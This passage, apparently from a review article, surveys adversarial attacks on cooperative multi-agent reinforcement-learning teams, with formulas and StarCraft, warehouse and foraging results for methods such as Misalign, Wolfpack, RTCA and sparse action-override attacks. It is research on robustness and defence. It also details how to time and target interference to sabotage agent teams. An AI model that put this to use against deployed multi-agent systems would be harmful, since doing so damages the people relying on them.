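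The construction Andam and colleagues use only works when the number of columns is a power of two, so they leave any remaining numbers in the observation unchanged. On 10m_vs_11m, the attack changes 64 of the 105 numbers in an observation. Random noise changes all 105, which may put the Hadamard attack at a disadvantage on some tasks. The attacker also has to know how many numbers an observation contains and be able to alter them.

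### Results in 22 environments

Andam and colleagues tested both attacks on 22 tasks. Ten come from Level-Based Foraging, where three or four agents collect food on a grid. Six come from a simulated warehouse where four robots fetch shelves, and six are StarCraft battles with 5, 10 or 27 agents. The researchers trained teams with QMIX and MAPPO (only MAPPO in the warehouse) and compared the attacks with several kinds of random noise and with a white-box attack.

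By default, both attacks falsify every agent's observations, so they are evidence about an attacker who knows little but can interfere with the whole team. Lin and colleagues studied almost the reverse situation.

In foraging, both attacks substantially reduced the return, and they did the most harm when the agents had to surround food together to collect it. Andam and colleagues also measured how much longer Misalign made each episode. The table shows their results for three agents on an eight-by-eight grid.

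| What agents see | Must all surround the food? | $\epsilon = 0.1$ | $\epsilon = 0.25$ | $\epsilon = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole grid | No | +6% | +76% | +193% |
| Whole grid | Yes | +11% | +189% | +227% |
| Two squares around them | No | +5% | +44% | +72% |
| Two squares around them | Yes | +10% | +152% | +171% |
| One square around them | No | +1% | +4% | +12% |

The pattern supports their account of how the attack works. Misalign had little effect when agents saw only one square around them, and so had few observations in common, but it had much more when the task required close cooperation. On three of these tasks, raising $\epsilon$ from 0.5 to 0.75 left the increase unchanged, which suggests that episodes were already running to the time limit and the team was probably failing at the task, not just taking longer.

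In the warehouse, both attacks worked on all six tasks. When the robots saw only a three-by-three area, the Hadamard attack did more damage than Misalign, although it uses less information. This makes sense because a predictor learns little from teammates that see different things. The gap narrowed as the robots' view widened.

The results were reversed in StarCraft, where Misalign was effective in all six battles, including the one with 27 Marines, even though the attacker lost access to agents as they died. In several battles the Hadamard attack was barely better than random noise of the same size, so its careful arrangement of directions apparently added little there.

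Andam and colleagues measured returns, not win rates, so their StarCraft results can't be set directly beside the 0% and 28% of AdapAM.

### How much data and how many agents

Misalign needs little data. The main experiments used observations from 5,000 time steps, but 1,000 worked about as well, and 100,000 brought no visible improvement. Andam and colleagues contrast this with the millions of samples they say cMBA requires. This somewhat overstates the difference, since Pham and colleagues found that a model trained on 200,000 transitions was good enough for cMBA.

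The researchers also tried attacking only some of the agents. For Misalign, they chose the agents whose observations the predictor reconstructed best, reasoning that these were the most likely to be coordinating. Misalign remained strong when it targeted at least half the team. With fewer targets it weakened, though less than the Hadamard attack did with randomly chosen agents.

Using the predictor to choose which agents to attack with Hadamard perturbations increased the loss of return by an average of 11.5 percentage points in foraging and about 6 in both the warehouse and StarCraft. The largest increase, 57.7 points, came from attacking two agents in a foraging task where all three had to surround the food. When only one agent was attacked on that task, using the predictor to choose it added less than 4 points.

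### How much damage remains

An attacker seems to lose little by not having the team's weights, as long as it can still watch what the agents do. AdapAM reduced two StarCraft teams to no wins using copies of the agents, and such copies may not even have to be very accurate. In *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (2026), an attacker who saw only the queues on its own approach to a junction trained a copy of the controller that was good enough for the attack, even though it matched the controller's decisions about 79% of the time, compared with 99% for a copy trained on everything.

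An attacker who cannot see the agents' actions is at a greater disadvantage, because it can no longer target a particular mistake. Misalign compensates by disturbing many agents at once. When the attacker cannot see observations either, the damage depends heavily on the task. It stayed high in foraging and the warehouse, but in several StarCraft battles the attack was about as effective as random noise. No experiment here combines the least knowledge with the least control, so it remains unknown whether an attacker who can see and falsify only one StarCraft agent's observations could still defeat the team.

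## How few time steps an attack needs

Almost every attacker described so far interfered throughout the game. Even at its lowest setting, AdapAM disturbed 15% of the time steps. In *Sparse Adversarial Attack in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu and Zhang (2022) changed far fewer, in some cases only three or four actions a game. They studied sparse attacks because they expect real faults and sabotage to be occasional. An owner soon replaces a machine that keeps failing, and a team soon expels a spy who sabotages it at every turn.

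### An attacker that pays for each intervention

Hu and Zhang's attacker controls a fixed set of agents and replaces their actions directly. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \big(r_t + \lambda\, n_t\big)\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the team's reward at time step $t$ and $n_t$ is the number of controlled agents whose own choice of action the attacker overrides at that step. Each override adds $\lambda$ to the total, and letting a choice stand adds nothing. An override is therefore worthwhile only if it should cost the team more than $\lambda$ in reward, and a larger $\lambda$ leads to fewer of them. Hu and Zhang first wrote the problem with a hard limit on the number of overrides, then switched to the penalty so that they didn't have to pick the limit in advance. Their step counts are therefore averages, and a single game may contain more.

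The teammates' policies stay fixed, so standard methods can solve this problem too. Hu and Zhang trained both the team and the attacker with QMIX, and the attacker trained against the same team it later attacked.

Earlier attacks on single agents had forced the agent to take its worst action when its best and worst actions differed most in value. Hu and Zhang constructed a small game in which this rule fails. An agent makes a series of two-way choices and receives one payoff at the end, which is 50 if it plays perfectly. After a wrong choice at point A it can still get 48, and after a wrong choice at a later point B it can still get 49. The rule selects A, where the gap is larger. But a wrong choice at B followed by a wrong final choice gives −100, while no other payoff in the game is below 0. An attacker with two interventions should therefore use them at B and at the final choice. The action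 values don't reflect this danger because they assume perfect play after the first mistake, which is also why Lin and colleagues could not rely on them to find the most harmful action.

### A handful of changed actions

Hu and Zhang tested their attack on QMIX teams in eight StarCraft maps. They left out the all-Marine maps where the team is outnumbered, because a team is easier to attack on a map that is harder to win. They trained each attacker five times, discarded the runs with the highest and lowest win rates, and measured the other three over 1,000 games each. The table shows the ranges for those three runs.

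| Map | Agents controlled | Win rate before | Win rate under attack | Changed actions per game | Time steps per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 1 of 3 Marines | 97.2% | 0% | 4.3 | 23 |
| 8m | 1 of 8 Marines | 87.9% | 0.1–0.2% | 5.0–7.2 | 26–27 |
| 8m | 2 of 8 Marines | 87.9% | 8.4–12.8% | 3.5–3.8 | 26–27 |
| 2s3z | 1 of 5, probably a Stalker | 97.5% | 0.4–0.5% | 10.9–11.5 | 119–120 |
| 1c3s5z | The only Colossus | 99.5% | 0.3% | 3.5–3.6 | 46–47 |
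| 1c3s5z | 1 of 3 Stalkers | 99.5% | 83.6–84.2% | 13.4–14.7 | 65–69 |
| 1c3s5z | 1 of 5 Zealots | 99.5% | 92.5–92.7% | 9.0–10.9 | 49 |
| 25m | 1 of 25 Marines | 98.4% | 65.7–73.8% | 45–52 | 57–63 |
| 25m | 5 of 25 Marines | 98.4% | 16.2–19.3% | 18.6 in all | 56–59 |

The abstract gives 1 agent of 8, 5 agents of 25 and 3 time steps of 40 as examples of how little the attack needs, but these don't all come from one experiment. When the attacker controlled one Marine of eight, it needed five to seven steps of about 27. The result closest to 3 in 40 involved the Colossus, a large walking machine worth far more to the team than any of its other eight units. The team lost almost every game when the attacker changed three or four of the Colossus's actions, but usually won when the attacker controlled a Stalker or a Zealot instead and changed three or four times as many. When the attacker controlled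 one Marine of 25, the team still won about two games in three, even with interference at most time steps.

SMAC stops a battle on the 2s3z map after 120 steps, so the games in this result, which averaged 119 to 120 steps, nearly all ended in defeat by timeout. Evidently neither side wiped out the other. The number of changed actions is a safer measure of the attack than the share of steps, because long games make the attack look sparser than it is. Eleven steps are 9% of a 120-step game but a quarter of a 45-step game, which was about the usual length when the attacker controlled a different unit on the same map.

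The timing of an attack matters a lot on 8m. An attacker that forced one Marine to take its lowest-valued action in a random quarter of the time steps cut the team's win rate to 33.7%. An attacker that forced the same kind of action but learned when to intervene cut it to 0.6%, with an average of 6.4 interventions. Learning which action to force as well as when made little further difference on 8m, but it did elsewhere. On 25m with five agents, the attacker that learned only the timing changed about 56 actions, and the team still won 35.9% of its games. The full method, which learned both, roughly halved that win rate with about a third as many changes.

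Some of the unattacked win rates look too low. On 8m, when two Marines took random actions in 15% of the time steps, the team won 97.6% of its games, nearly ten points more than with no attack. Hu and Zhang don't comment on this. A little randomness may have helped a team stuck in bad habits, or the unattacked figure may come from a weaker run, but neither would explain a fall in the win rate to almost zero.

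The results were similar for teams trained with VDN and with QTRAN, another method that combines agents' values. When the attack changed four or five of the Colossus's actions, the VDN team won about 4% of its games and the QTRAN team won none.

### Attacking the agents that come to help

Lee and colleagues observe, by contrast, that when an attacker briefly disturbs one agent, the others can often compensate. Their Wolfpack attack therefore targets the teammates that would help. The attacker picks one agent at random and replaces its action for a single time step. For the next $t_{WP}$ steps, it instead replaces the actions of $m$ teammates that would otherwise have responded. Each replacement is the action that gives the lowest team value $Q_{tot}$.

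An attacker who may do this $K_{WP}$ times in a game can interfere in at most

$$K = K_{WP} \times (t_{WP} + 1)$$

time steps. Lee and colleagues set $t_{WP} = 3$, so one attack takes four steps and two take eight. $K$ counts steps, not actions. On 8m there are three helpers, so one attack can change $1 + 3 \times 3 = 10$ actions. On MMM there are four, and two attacks can change $2 \times (1 + 3 \times 4) = 26$.

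To find the helpers, the attacker first computes how far its initial interference lowers the team value:

$$\Delta Q_{tot} = Q_{tot}(s, \mathbf{a}) - Q_{tot}(s, \tilde{\mathbf{a}}),$$

where $\tilde{\mathbf{a}}$ is the joint action after the change. It then works out how each teammate $j$'s values would move if training took one small step to make up for the loss,

$$\tilde{Q}_j = Q_j - \alpha \frac{\partial \Delta Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_j},$$

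with $\alpha$ as the size of the step. The team's networks do not actually change. The attacker converts the old and new values into probabilities over actions, measures how far apart the two sets are, and selects the $m$ teammates with the largest shifts.

Lee and colleagues illustrate the choice with a game on MMM. The attacker forces one unit to walk towards the enemy instead of shooting. The method then selects the Medivac that would have healed this unit, a unit that would have shielded it, and two that were shooting at the enemies around it. A simpler rule, which selects the teammates with the most similar observations, missed the Medivac and the shielding unit, which then saved the exposed unit.

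Taken literally, the formula should not single out any teammate in VDN, because VDN adds up the agents' values and a teammate's value then cancels out of $\Delta Q_{tot}$. Wolfpack still cut the average win rate of VDN teams from 95.6% to 44.1%. Either the code does more than the formula, or much of the damage comes from disturbing several agents at once, whichever ones they are.

### Choosing the moment

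The attacker also needs to decide when to begin. The best moment should be the one with the largest total loss of team value over the whole attack,

$$\Delta Q^{WP}_t = \sum_{l=t}^{t+t_{WP}} \Delta Q_{tot,\,l}.$$

The attacker can't try every moment in the real game, so Lee and colleagues train a transformer on recorded games to predict the coming states and observations. From these they estimate the loss for an attack that begins at each of the next 20 time steps. The probability of beginning now is

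$$P_t = \frac{\exp(\Delta \hat{Q}^{WP}_t / T)}{\sum_{l=t}^{t+19} \exp(\Delta \hat{Q}^{WP}_l / T)}.$$

The temperature $T$ sets how strongly the attacker favours the best moment to attack. Suppose the attacker looks three steps ahead and predicts losses of 1, 2 and 1. With $T = 0.5$, the value Lee and colleagues use, it begins the attack now with a probability of 11%. If the forecast at the next step is 2, 1 and 1, the probability rises to 79%. With $T = 10$, the two probabilities would be 32% and 36%, close to choosing at random.

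Wolfpack chooses when to attack and which replacement actions to use based on the team's own values, so it has the weakness that Hu and Zhang's small game exposes. It can overlook a mistake that seems to do little harm now but makes a much worse one possible later.

### What Wolfpack did to ordinary teams

For comparison, Lee and colleagues ran random interference and EGA, a single-agent attack from *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). EGA keeps a population of attackers and repeatedly replaces weak or redundant ones with new ones, so the population stays harmful and varied. In a test game, one attacker from the population chooses when to attack and which agent to target, then replaces that agent's action with the one the agent values least. All the attacks had the same limit on how many time steps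 they could target.

| Map | Step limit | Helpers attacked by Wolfpack | No attack | Random | EGA | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 8 | 2 | 98.0% | 80.4% | 54.0% | 39.8% |
| 3m | 4 or 8 | 1 | 99.2% | 69.6% | 66.5% | 31.0% |
| 3s_vs_3z | 8 or 4 | 1 | 99.2% | 91.4% | 72.4% | 84.4% |
| 8m | 4 | 3 | 97.6% | 69.0% | 71.2% | 11.4% |
| 1c3s5z | 8 | 4 | 99.1% | 94.8% | 83.0% | 59.2% |
| MMM | 8 | 4 | 99.2% | 66.4% | 70.6% | 10.4% |
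| Mean | | | 98.7% | 78.6% | 69.6% | 39.4% |

The paper gives conflicting values for two of the limits. Its results table gives one attack (four steps) for 3m and two attacks (eight steps) for 3s_vs_3z, while its list of settings gives eight steps for 3m and four for 3s_vs_3z. Someone may have swapped two columns. The limits for 8m and MMM, where the team fared worst, are the same in both places.

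On 8m, four time steps of interference were enough to make the team lose nearly nine games in ten. Much of the harm came after the attacker had stopped. In a game that Lee and colleagues describe, the attacker disturbed one Marine at step 5 and three healthier ones at steps 6 to 8. The first Marine stayed under concentrated fire and died between steps 10 and 19, and the enemy then killed the rest of the team.

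Wolfpack's advantage over EGA is largest where it may change several actions at once. On 3m and 3s_vs_3z there is only one helper, so both attacks change one action per step. Wolfpack did better than EGA on 3m and worse on 3s_vs_3z, so it is hard to tell how much of its overall lead comes from targeting helpers and how much from changing more actions. Lee and colleagues provide some evidence that targeting contributes. On 8m and MMM, the attack became weaker when they replaced the selected helpers with the teammates whose observations were most similar. It also became weaker when they chose the moment of attack at random.

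The results vary a lot between training runs. The standard deviations over five seeds are 13.3 points on 8m and 14.3 on MMM, both larger than the averages. When the same research group repeated the test in 2026 with new QMIX teams, the mean over the six maps stayed at about 40%, but the MMM team won 29.5% of its games instead of 10.4%.

### Why brief attacks on one agent look weak here

The 8m team won 71.2% of its games under EGA and almost none under Hu and Zhang's attack, though both attacks changed one agent's action at a time.

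| On 8m | Hu and Zhang | EGA | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents changed | The same Marine all game | One Marine at a time | One Marine, then three others |
| Time steps | 5–7 on average | At most 4 | At most 4, in a row |
| Changed actions | 5–7 on average | At most 4 | At most 10 |
| Replacement action | Learned | Lowest value for that agent | Lowest team value |
| Team's win rate | 0.1–0.2% | 71.2% | 11.4% |

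The number of steps explains part of the gap on 8m but not on 3m. On 3m, Hu and Zhang's attacker won every game with an average of 4.3 changed actions, while the team still won 66.5% of games against EGA, which was allowed at least four. The learned choice of action doesn't explain the 3m gap either. When Hu and Zhang's attacker learned only when to intervene and always made the agent take the lowest-valued action, the team again won no games, after an average of four interventions.

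The most likely explanation is that Hu and Zhang trained each attacker against the team it went on to attack, so it could learn that team's particular weaknesses. Lee and colleagues trained the attackers on separate random seeds so that the teams would face unfamiliar attacks, which probably means the attackers had trained against other teams. Yuan and colleagues also designed EGA to give a team varied opponents to train against, so an attacker drawn from its population may not be the most harmful one. On 8m and MMM, EGA did slightly less damage than random interference, so its learned timing evidently didn't help there, whereas good timing had made a very large difference in Hu and Zhang's test on 8m.

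The unit the attacker controls also matters on 1c3s5z. Under EGA, the team still won 83.0% of its games, about the same as when Hu and Zhang's attacker controlled a Stalker. Their attacker made the team collapse quickly only when it controlled the Colossus. Wolfpack picks its first target at random from the team's nine units.

A few well-timed actions by one agent can therefore ruin a small team, provided the attacker has rehearsed with that team. Wolfpack needs less rehearsal, but it requires access to several agents, the full state, and the values that the team's networks assign to each action.

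### Teams that have trained against brief attacks

Lee and colleagues propose training teams under Wolfpack attacks. QMIX teams trained this way won an average of 93.4% of games under Wolfpack, compared with 39.4% for ordinary teams. They won 99.4% when nobody attacked, and their lowest result was 83.6%, on the 8m map. Teams trained against EGA's varied single-agent attackers won 59.1% under Wolfpack, so training against attacks on one agent only partly prepared them for attacks on several.

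The defended teams won with the same army under the same kind of interference, so ten changed actions don't by themselves make a battle on 8m unwinnable. The difference was in how the undisturbed agents reacted. In one game on 8m, the defended Marines spread out so that the enemy's fire was less concentrated, and healthier ones stepped in front of the Marine the attacker had exposed.

This protection did not extend to an attack that lasts all game. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, split the team into two groups at random and stop them from cooperating. At every time step, the attacker blanks out the parts of each agent's observation that reveal most about the other group. In some steps it also replaces the smaller group's actions $\mathbf{a}^{1}$ with those that minimise

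$$D_{KL}\big(p(\mathbf{a}^{2} \mid \mathbf{a}^{1}, \boldsymbol{\tau}) \,\big\Vert\, p(\mathbf{a}^{2} \mid \boldsymbol{\tau})\big),$$

where $\mathbf{a}^{2}$ stands for the other group's actions and $\boldsymbol{\tau}$ for the agents' histories. The expression is small when the first group's actions give little information about what the second group is doing. In practice this usually makes units retreat. Attacks that pick low-valued actions often make units move back and forth instead, which the paper puts down to QMIX's unreliable values for actions it would not normally choose.

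On 8m, 1c3s5z and MMM, the attacker replaced actions in a quarter of the steps on average. On 3m, 3s_vs_3z and 2s3z, it did so at every step, but to no more than one agent. Ordinary QMIX teams won between 0% and 18.8% of their games, depending on the map. Teams trained against Wolfpack won between 0% and 26.2%, although they won at least 83.3% on every map under Wolfpack itself. The new attack differs from Wolfpack in length and also hides teammates from one another, so the results don't show which difference defeated the defence. Teams trained against the new attack won between 78.3% and 91.7% of their games.

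Lee, Kang and colleagues also tested teams in which one randomly chosen unit stood still for the whole battle. An ordinary QMIX team on 8m won 13.3% of these games. Hu and Zhang's attacker changed five to seven of one Marine's actions and otherwise let it follow its trained policy, and a similar team won almost no games. The two experiments used different teams, so the gap between 13.3% and nearly zero may not mean much, but a few badly timed actions seem to hurt this kind of team at least as much as a Marine that does nothing.

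## Which agents to attack, and how many

On 1c3s5z, where the team has nine agents, Hu and Zhang's attacker won nearly every game when it controlled the Colossus and lost most games when it controlled a Zealot. An attacker who can reach several agents can therefore gain a lot by choosing well, but the number of possible choices grows quickly. There are 28 ways to pick two Marines out of eight, and about 4.4 billion ways to pick eight agents out of 64.

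*Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (2024) measures how much one agent matters by replacing its actions with random ones at various time steps and checking how much the team's reward changes. Testing agents one at a time can mislead an attacker who can take over several. If two healers can each do the other's work, losing either one does the team little harm, but losing both may lead to defeat. Pham and colleagues addressed this by choosing a set of agents at each step, and Lee and colleagues by attacking the teammates that react most to a first attack.

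### Searching for the critical agents

Zhou and Liu (2023), in *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, search for the agents and their harmful actions together. At every time step, their attack, RTCA, looks for the set $\mathcal{M}$ of $M$ agents, and the actions for them, that give the lowest team value:

$$\min_{\mathcal{M},\, \mathbf{a}^{\mathcal{M}}} \tilde{Q}\big(s, \mathbf{a}^{\mathcal{M}}, \mathbf{a}^{-\mathcal{M}}\big),$$

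where $\mathbf{a}^{-\mathcal{M}}$ stands for what the other agents are about to do anyway.

The search uses differential evolution, which improves a population of candidate answers by combining them. Each of the 400 candidates is a list of agent numbers and actions. To make a new candidate, the method adds half the difference between two existing candidates to a third. If the first two name agents 7 and 3 and the third names agent 2, the new candidate names agent $2 + 0.5 \times (7 - 3) = 4$. The method then mixes the new candidate with an old one and keeps the result if it has a lower team value.

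Zhou and Liu took these settings from an attack that fools image classifiers by changing a single pixel. The arithmetic makes sense for images because neighbouring pixels tend to look alike, but an agent's number is only a label. The search is also unnecessary when the attacker can take over only one agent. On 8m, an agent has at most 14 actions, so there are at most 112 combinations of agent and action to check, fewer than the 400 candidates in the starting population. The maximum rises to 5,488 with two agents and 153,664 with three.

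QMIX's own team value is a poor guide to bad actions, for the reasons given earlier, so Zhou and Liu train a separate network for $\tilde{Q}$. It takes the full state and the joint action as inputs, without QMIX's restriction on how the agents' values combine. They fit it to the target

$$y = r + \gamma\, \tilde{Q}(s', \mathbf{a}'),$$

where $\mathbf{a}'$ is what the team actually does next. This rule is called Sarsa, and it replaces the best possible next action in QMIX's target with the real one. During training, the agents sometimes act at random so that the network also sees bad choices. The attacker doesn't have to retrain it when $M$ changes.

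Finally, RTCA falsifies the chosen agents' observations with one step of the fast gradient sign method, changing each reading by at most 0.1. This requires access to the agents' weights.

### One attacked agent or two

Zhou and Liu attacked teams trained with QMIX and with VDN. They compared RTCA with four other attacks, which picked their agents at random at each step. Random noise and ATLA, which trains a network to produce false observations, never brought a team's win rate below 74%. The table gives win rates for RTCA and the two stronger alternatives. One is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) without a target action, and the other is PAAD, which learns a harmful joint action and then a perturbation to produce it.

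| Map | Team | No attack | FGSM, 1 agent | PAAD, 1 agent | RTCA, 1 agent | FGSM, 2 agents | PAAD, 2 agents | RTCA, 2 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8m | QMIX | 97% | 90% | 77% | 84% | 42% | 52% | 29% |
| 8m | VDN | 100% | 68% | 87% | 68% | 16% | 23% | 6% |
| 2s3z | QMIX | 97% | 65% | 87% | 52% | 13% | 10% | 10% |
| 2s3z | VDN | 90% | 45% | 48% | 52% | 3% | 3% | 6% |
| 3s5z | QMIX | 90% | 65% | 65% | 32% | 13% | 10% | 0% |
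| 3s5z | VDN | 84% | 42% | 52% | 6% | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| 3s6z | QMIX | 90% | 61% | 48% | 35% | 6% | 16% | 6% |

Zhou and Liu report 32 games per setting, but the win rates fit 31 better. For example, 48% matches 15 wins in 31 games, and no number of wins in 32 games rounds to 48%. With so few games, chance can move a win rate near 50% by about 18 points in either direction, so many of the gaps between attacks are too small to show which attack is stronger.

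The gaps on 3s5z are large enough to take seriously. That team has three Stalkers and five Zealots, so a randomly chosen agent is often a less important unit. On 8m, where every unit is a Marine, PAAD did slightly better than RTCA against the QMIX team when each attacked one agent. But PAAD and ATLA were at a disadvantage because Zhou and Liu trained them to attack all the agents at once, then let them attack only one or two.

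The separate network mattered most against VDN teams. With one agent under attack on 2s3z, the VDN team won 87% of its games when Zhou and Liu used VDN's own sum as the team value, and 52% when they used the Sarsa network. Against QMIX teams, the two methods gave similar results. A network trained on one team's games also worked against the other team on most maps, so an attacker may be able to learn which agents are critical without watching the target team.

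RTCA still did much less damage on 2s3z than the attack by Lin and colleagues, even though RTCA could switch between agents and the other attack always deceived the same Stalker. Freedom to choose the agent evidently doesn't make up for a weak choice of action. RTCA looks for the action that seems worst now, assuming the team then carries on as usual, and doesn't plan a series of mistakes. One small step of the gradient method may also fail to produce the target action.

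On 8m, the second attacked agent did more harm than the first. Attacking one agent lowered the QMIX team's reward by 0.9, and attacking a second lowered it by another 4.7. Perhaps a team of eight Marines can compensate for one deceived member but not for two. On the three mixed maps, each attacked agent lowered the QMIX team's reward by about 3 points.

Theory allows for even faster growth. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* proves that attacking $m$ agents for one step raises the expected safety cost by at most

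$$2 m^2 \epsilon L c \left(p + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

Here $\epsilon$ limits the change to each reading, $L$ measures how sharply the agents' policies react to such changes, $c$ limits one agent's influence on safety, and $p$ is the highest probability that any joint action leads straight to an unsafe state. Doubling the number of attacked agents quadruples this upper bound, whereas doubling the perturbation only doubles it. The measured safety costs rose more slowly. In a simulated hand-manipulation task with six agents, attacking three instead of one multiplied the added safety cost by 1.6 to 3.2, depending on the training method, but growth with the square of $m$ would have multiplied it by nine.

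The benefit of choosing carefully also depends on how many agents the attacker can compromise. When Andam and colleagues attacked three of the ten Marines on 10m_vs_11m with their Hadamard perturbations, choosing those three with their predictor increased the loss of return by 4 to 10 percentage points. With seven Marines, using the predictor increased the loss by 14 points at the smallest perturbation and not at all at the larger ones.

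### Teams of hundreds

In a team of hundreds, a policy cannot take every other agent as a separate input. Mean-field methods replace the others with an average, so each agent acts on its own state and the distribution of states across the team. One compromised agent among 100 can shift that distribution by only 1%. *Adversarial Attacks in Cooperative AI* (2021) points out that many such negligible shifts can add up.

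Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ask which $k$ agents of such a team would do the most harm if an attacker controlled them. The problem has two levels:

$$\min_{\mathcal{K}:\, |\mathcal{K}| = k} \;\; \min_{\pi_\alpha} \; J(\pi_\alpha, \pi_\beta).$$

The upper level picks the set $\mathcal{K}$ of agents to attack, and the lower level trains the most harmful policy $\pi_\alpha$ for them while the rest of the team follows its usual policy $\pi_\beta$. Each set needs its own training run. In a simulated battle with eight compromised agents out of 64, one run takes about 1.4 hours, so trying all 4.4 billion sets would take about 700,000 years of computing.

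The upper level is hard even without the training. Li, Mao and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. They show that a fast method for finding the most harmful set of agents in any team would also solve every maximum coverage problem, in which one must choose $k$ sets that together contain as many items as possible. For example, suppose compromised robots can block the doors near them, and the attacker may take two robots. Robot A can block doors 2, 3, 4 and 5, robot B can block 1, 2 and 3, and robot C can block 4, 5 and 6. If the attacker picks the most harmful robot first, it takes A, and adding either of the others brings the total to only five doors, whereas B and C together block all six.

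To avoid the training runs, Li, Mao and colleagues estimate the result of the worst attack from 100 recorded games of normal play. They learn a value $V^i(s^i, \mu, \epsilon^i, \xi)$ for each agent, where $\mu$ is the distribution of states across the team, $\epsilon^i$ is 1 if the agent itself is compromised and 0 if not, and $\xi$ is the fraction of the team that is compromised. At each step, they subtract a penalty from the ordinary value:

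$$(\epsilon^i + \xi + \epsilon^i \xi)\, \lVert Q^i \rVert_q.$$

The norm $\lVert Q^i \rVert_q$ measures the overall size of the agent's action values. The penalty comes from a standard optimisation result that replaces a search over all bounded deviations with a formula. With eight of 64 agents compromised, $\xi$ is 0.125, and the multiplier is 1.25 for a compromised agent and 0.125 for every other agent.

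An attacker can now score a set of agents without training any agent to attack. The greedy version repeatedly adds the agent that lowers the estimate most, and takes less than a second. The learned version uses reinforcement learning to pick agents in sequence, so it can in principle accept a weaker first pick to get a better final set.

Once the attacker has chosen how many agents to compromise, $\xi$ is fixed, and each agent's value depends only on its own situation and on whether it is compromised. The best set according to the estimate is therefore the $k$ agents with the largest individual drops, which a computer can find by sorting. The estimate does not account for A and B blocking some of the same doors. Li, Mao and colleagues prove that separating the two levels preserves the best solution, but the derivation treats the action values as fixed, and sorting cannot solve every coverage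 problem. They also present a map of how one compromised agent affects its neighbours, but by their formula the map would look the same whichever agent was compromised.

The estimates still predicted the results of real attacks well, with a correlation of 0.97 in the battle and 0.91 in a task where taxis move to where passengers are waiting. The agents with the largest individual drops were those nearest the enemy in the battle and those near the busy centre in the taxi task.

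The table gives the team's reward in the battle, averaged over five seeds, when the attacker fully controlled the chosen agents. Lower rewards are worse for the team.

| Team | Compromised | Share | Random choice | RTCA | Greedy | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8 | 12.5% | 298 | 301 | 288 | 282 |
| 64 | 16 | 25% | 97 | 86 | 72 | 78 |
| 64 | 32 | 50% | −153 | −193 | −214 | −930 |
| 144 | 18 | 12.5% | 731 | 650 | 611 | 505 |
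| 144 | 36 | 25% | 250 | 155 | 86 | 86 |
| 144 | 72 | 50% | −1,809 | −2,221 | −2,580 | −2,838 |

The number of agents attacked mattered more here than which ones. With eight of 64 agents under attack, the best selection lowered the reward by 17 more than a random one, well within the variation between seeds. Doubling the number of randomly chosen agents lowered it by 201. Partial control also weakened the attack. When the attacker decided only 70% of the moves of 72 agents, the larger team's reward under the learned selection was −406 instead of −2,838.

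Across the battle, the taxis and a third task, at least one of the two new methods did more damage than every alternative in 17 of 18 settings. The exception was when 16 of the 100 taxis were compromised, where the learned selection did less damage than a random one. The taxi team's reward was higher with more compromised agents, so the taxi results can only be used to compare ways of choosing the same number of agents.

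The third task is the Vicsek model, a rule-based flock in which each member turns to match its neighbours' direction. Li, Mao and colleagues compromised 20%, 35% and 50% of flocks of 100 and 400. The attacker's score is negative, and closer to zero is better. With 80 of 400 members compromised, the score improved from −884 when they were chosen at random to −660 when the choice was learned, so choosing whom to attack still helped when the flock followed hand-written rules.

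### When each agent has its own price

So far, every agent has counted equally against the attacker's budget. In practice, some robots may be farther away or better protected than others. *Optimal Cost Constrained Adversarial Attacks for Multiple Agent Systems* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) assigns a separate cost to each pair of attacker and target. Several attackers, each with a limited budget, falsify the targets' beliefs about their own locations.

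When a budget has to last the whole game, the attackers must decide what to spend now and what to save. Lu and colleagues solve this by dynamic programming, which starts at the last time step and works backwards. In simplified form, with $b$ as the remaining budget and $c(x)$ as the price of attack $x$,

$$V_t(s, b) = \min_{x:\, c(x) \le b} \mathbb{E}\big[r_t + V_{t+1}(s', b - c(x))\big].$$

In an invented example, an attacker has a budget of 4 for two time steps. Attacking agent X uses 3 units of the budget, and attacking agent Y uses 2. An attack on X reduces the targets' reward by 5 points in the first step or 6 in the second, and an attack on Y reduces it by 3 or 4. The attacker works backwards, first finding the best use of every possible remaining budget in the second step, then comparing the total reward lost over both steps.

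| First step (invented numbers) | Loss | Budget left | Best second step | Loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 4 | X | 6 | 6 |
| X | 5 | 1 | No attack | 0 | 5 |
| Y | 3 | 2 | Y | 4 | 7 |

Attacking X first does the most immediate damage, and the most per unit of budget, but leads to the worst total.

In Lu and colleagues' own test, two attackers and two targets moved between three places on a circle for five time steps. The targets earned 51% of their normal reward, and 61% of what they earned when the attackers used their budgets at random. Each attacker had a budget of 10. The first used 3 to attack one target and 2 to attack the other. The second used 1 for either, so it had enough to attack both at every step. The budget therefore hardly limited the attack, unless it takes both attackers to deceive a target. In a second version, the budgets were smaller and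 refilled at each step, and the chance of success grew with the amount used. The targets then earned 28% of their normal reward.

The targets are selfish and their movements don't affect each other, so the test has no teamwork to disrupt. The method also has to consider every combination of true and false locations. Two targets in three places have 81 combinations, but 27 targets would have about $6 \times 10^{25}$, before counting the budgets. For large teams, an attacker would need an approximation.

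### Numbers and fractions

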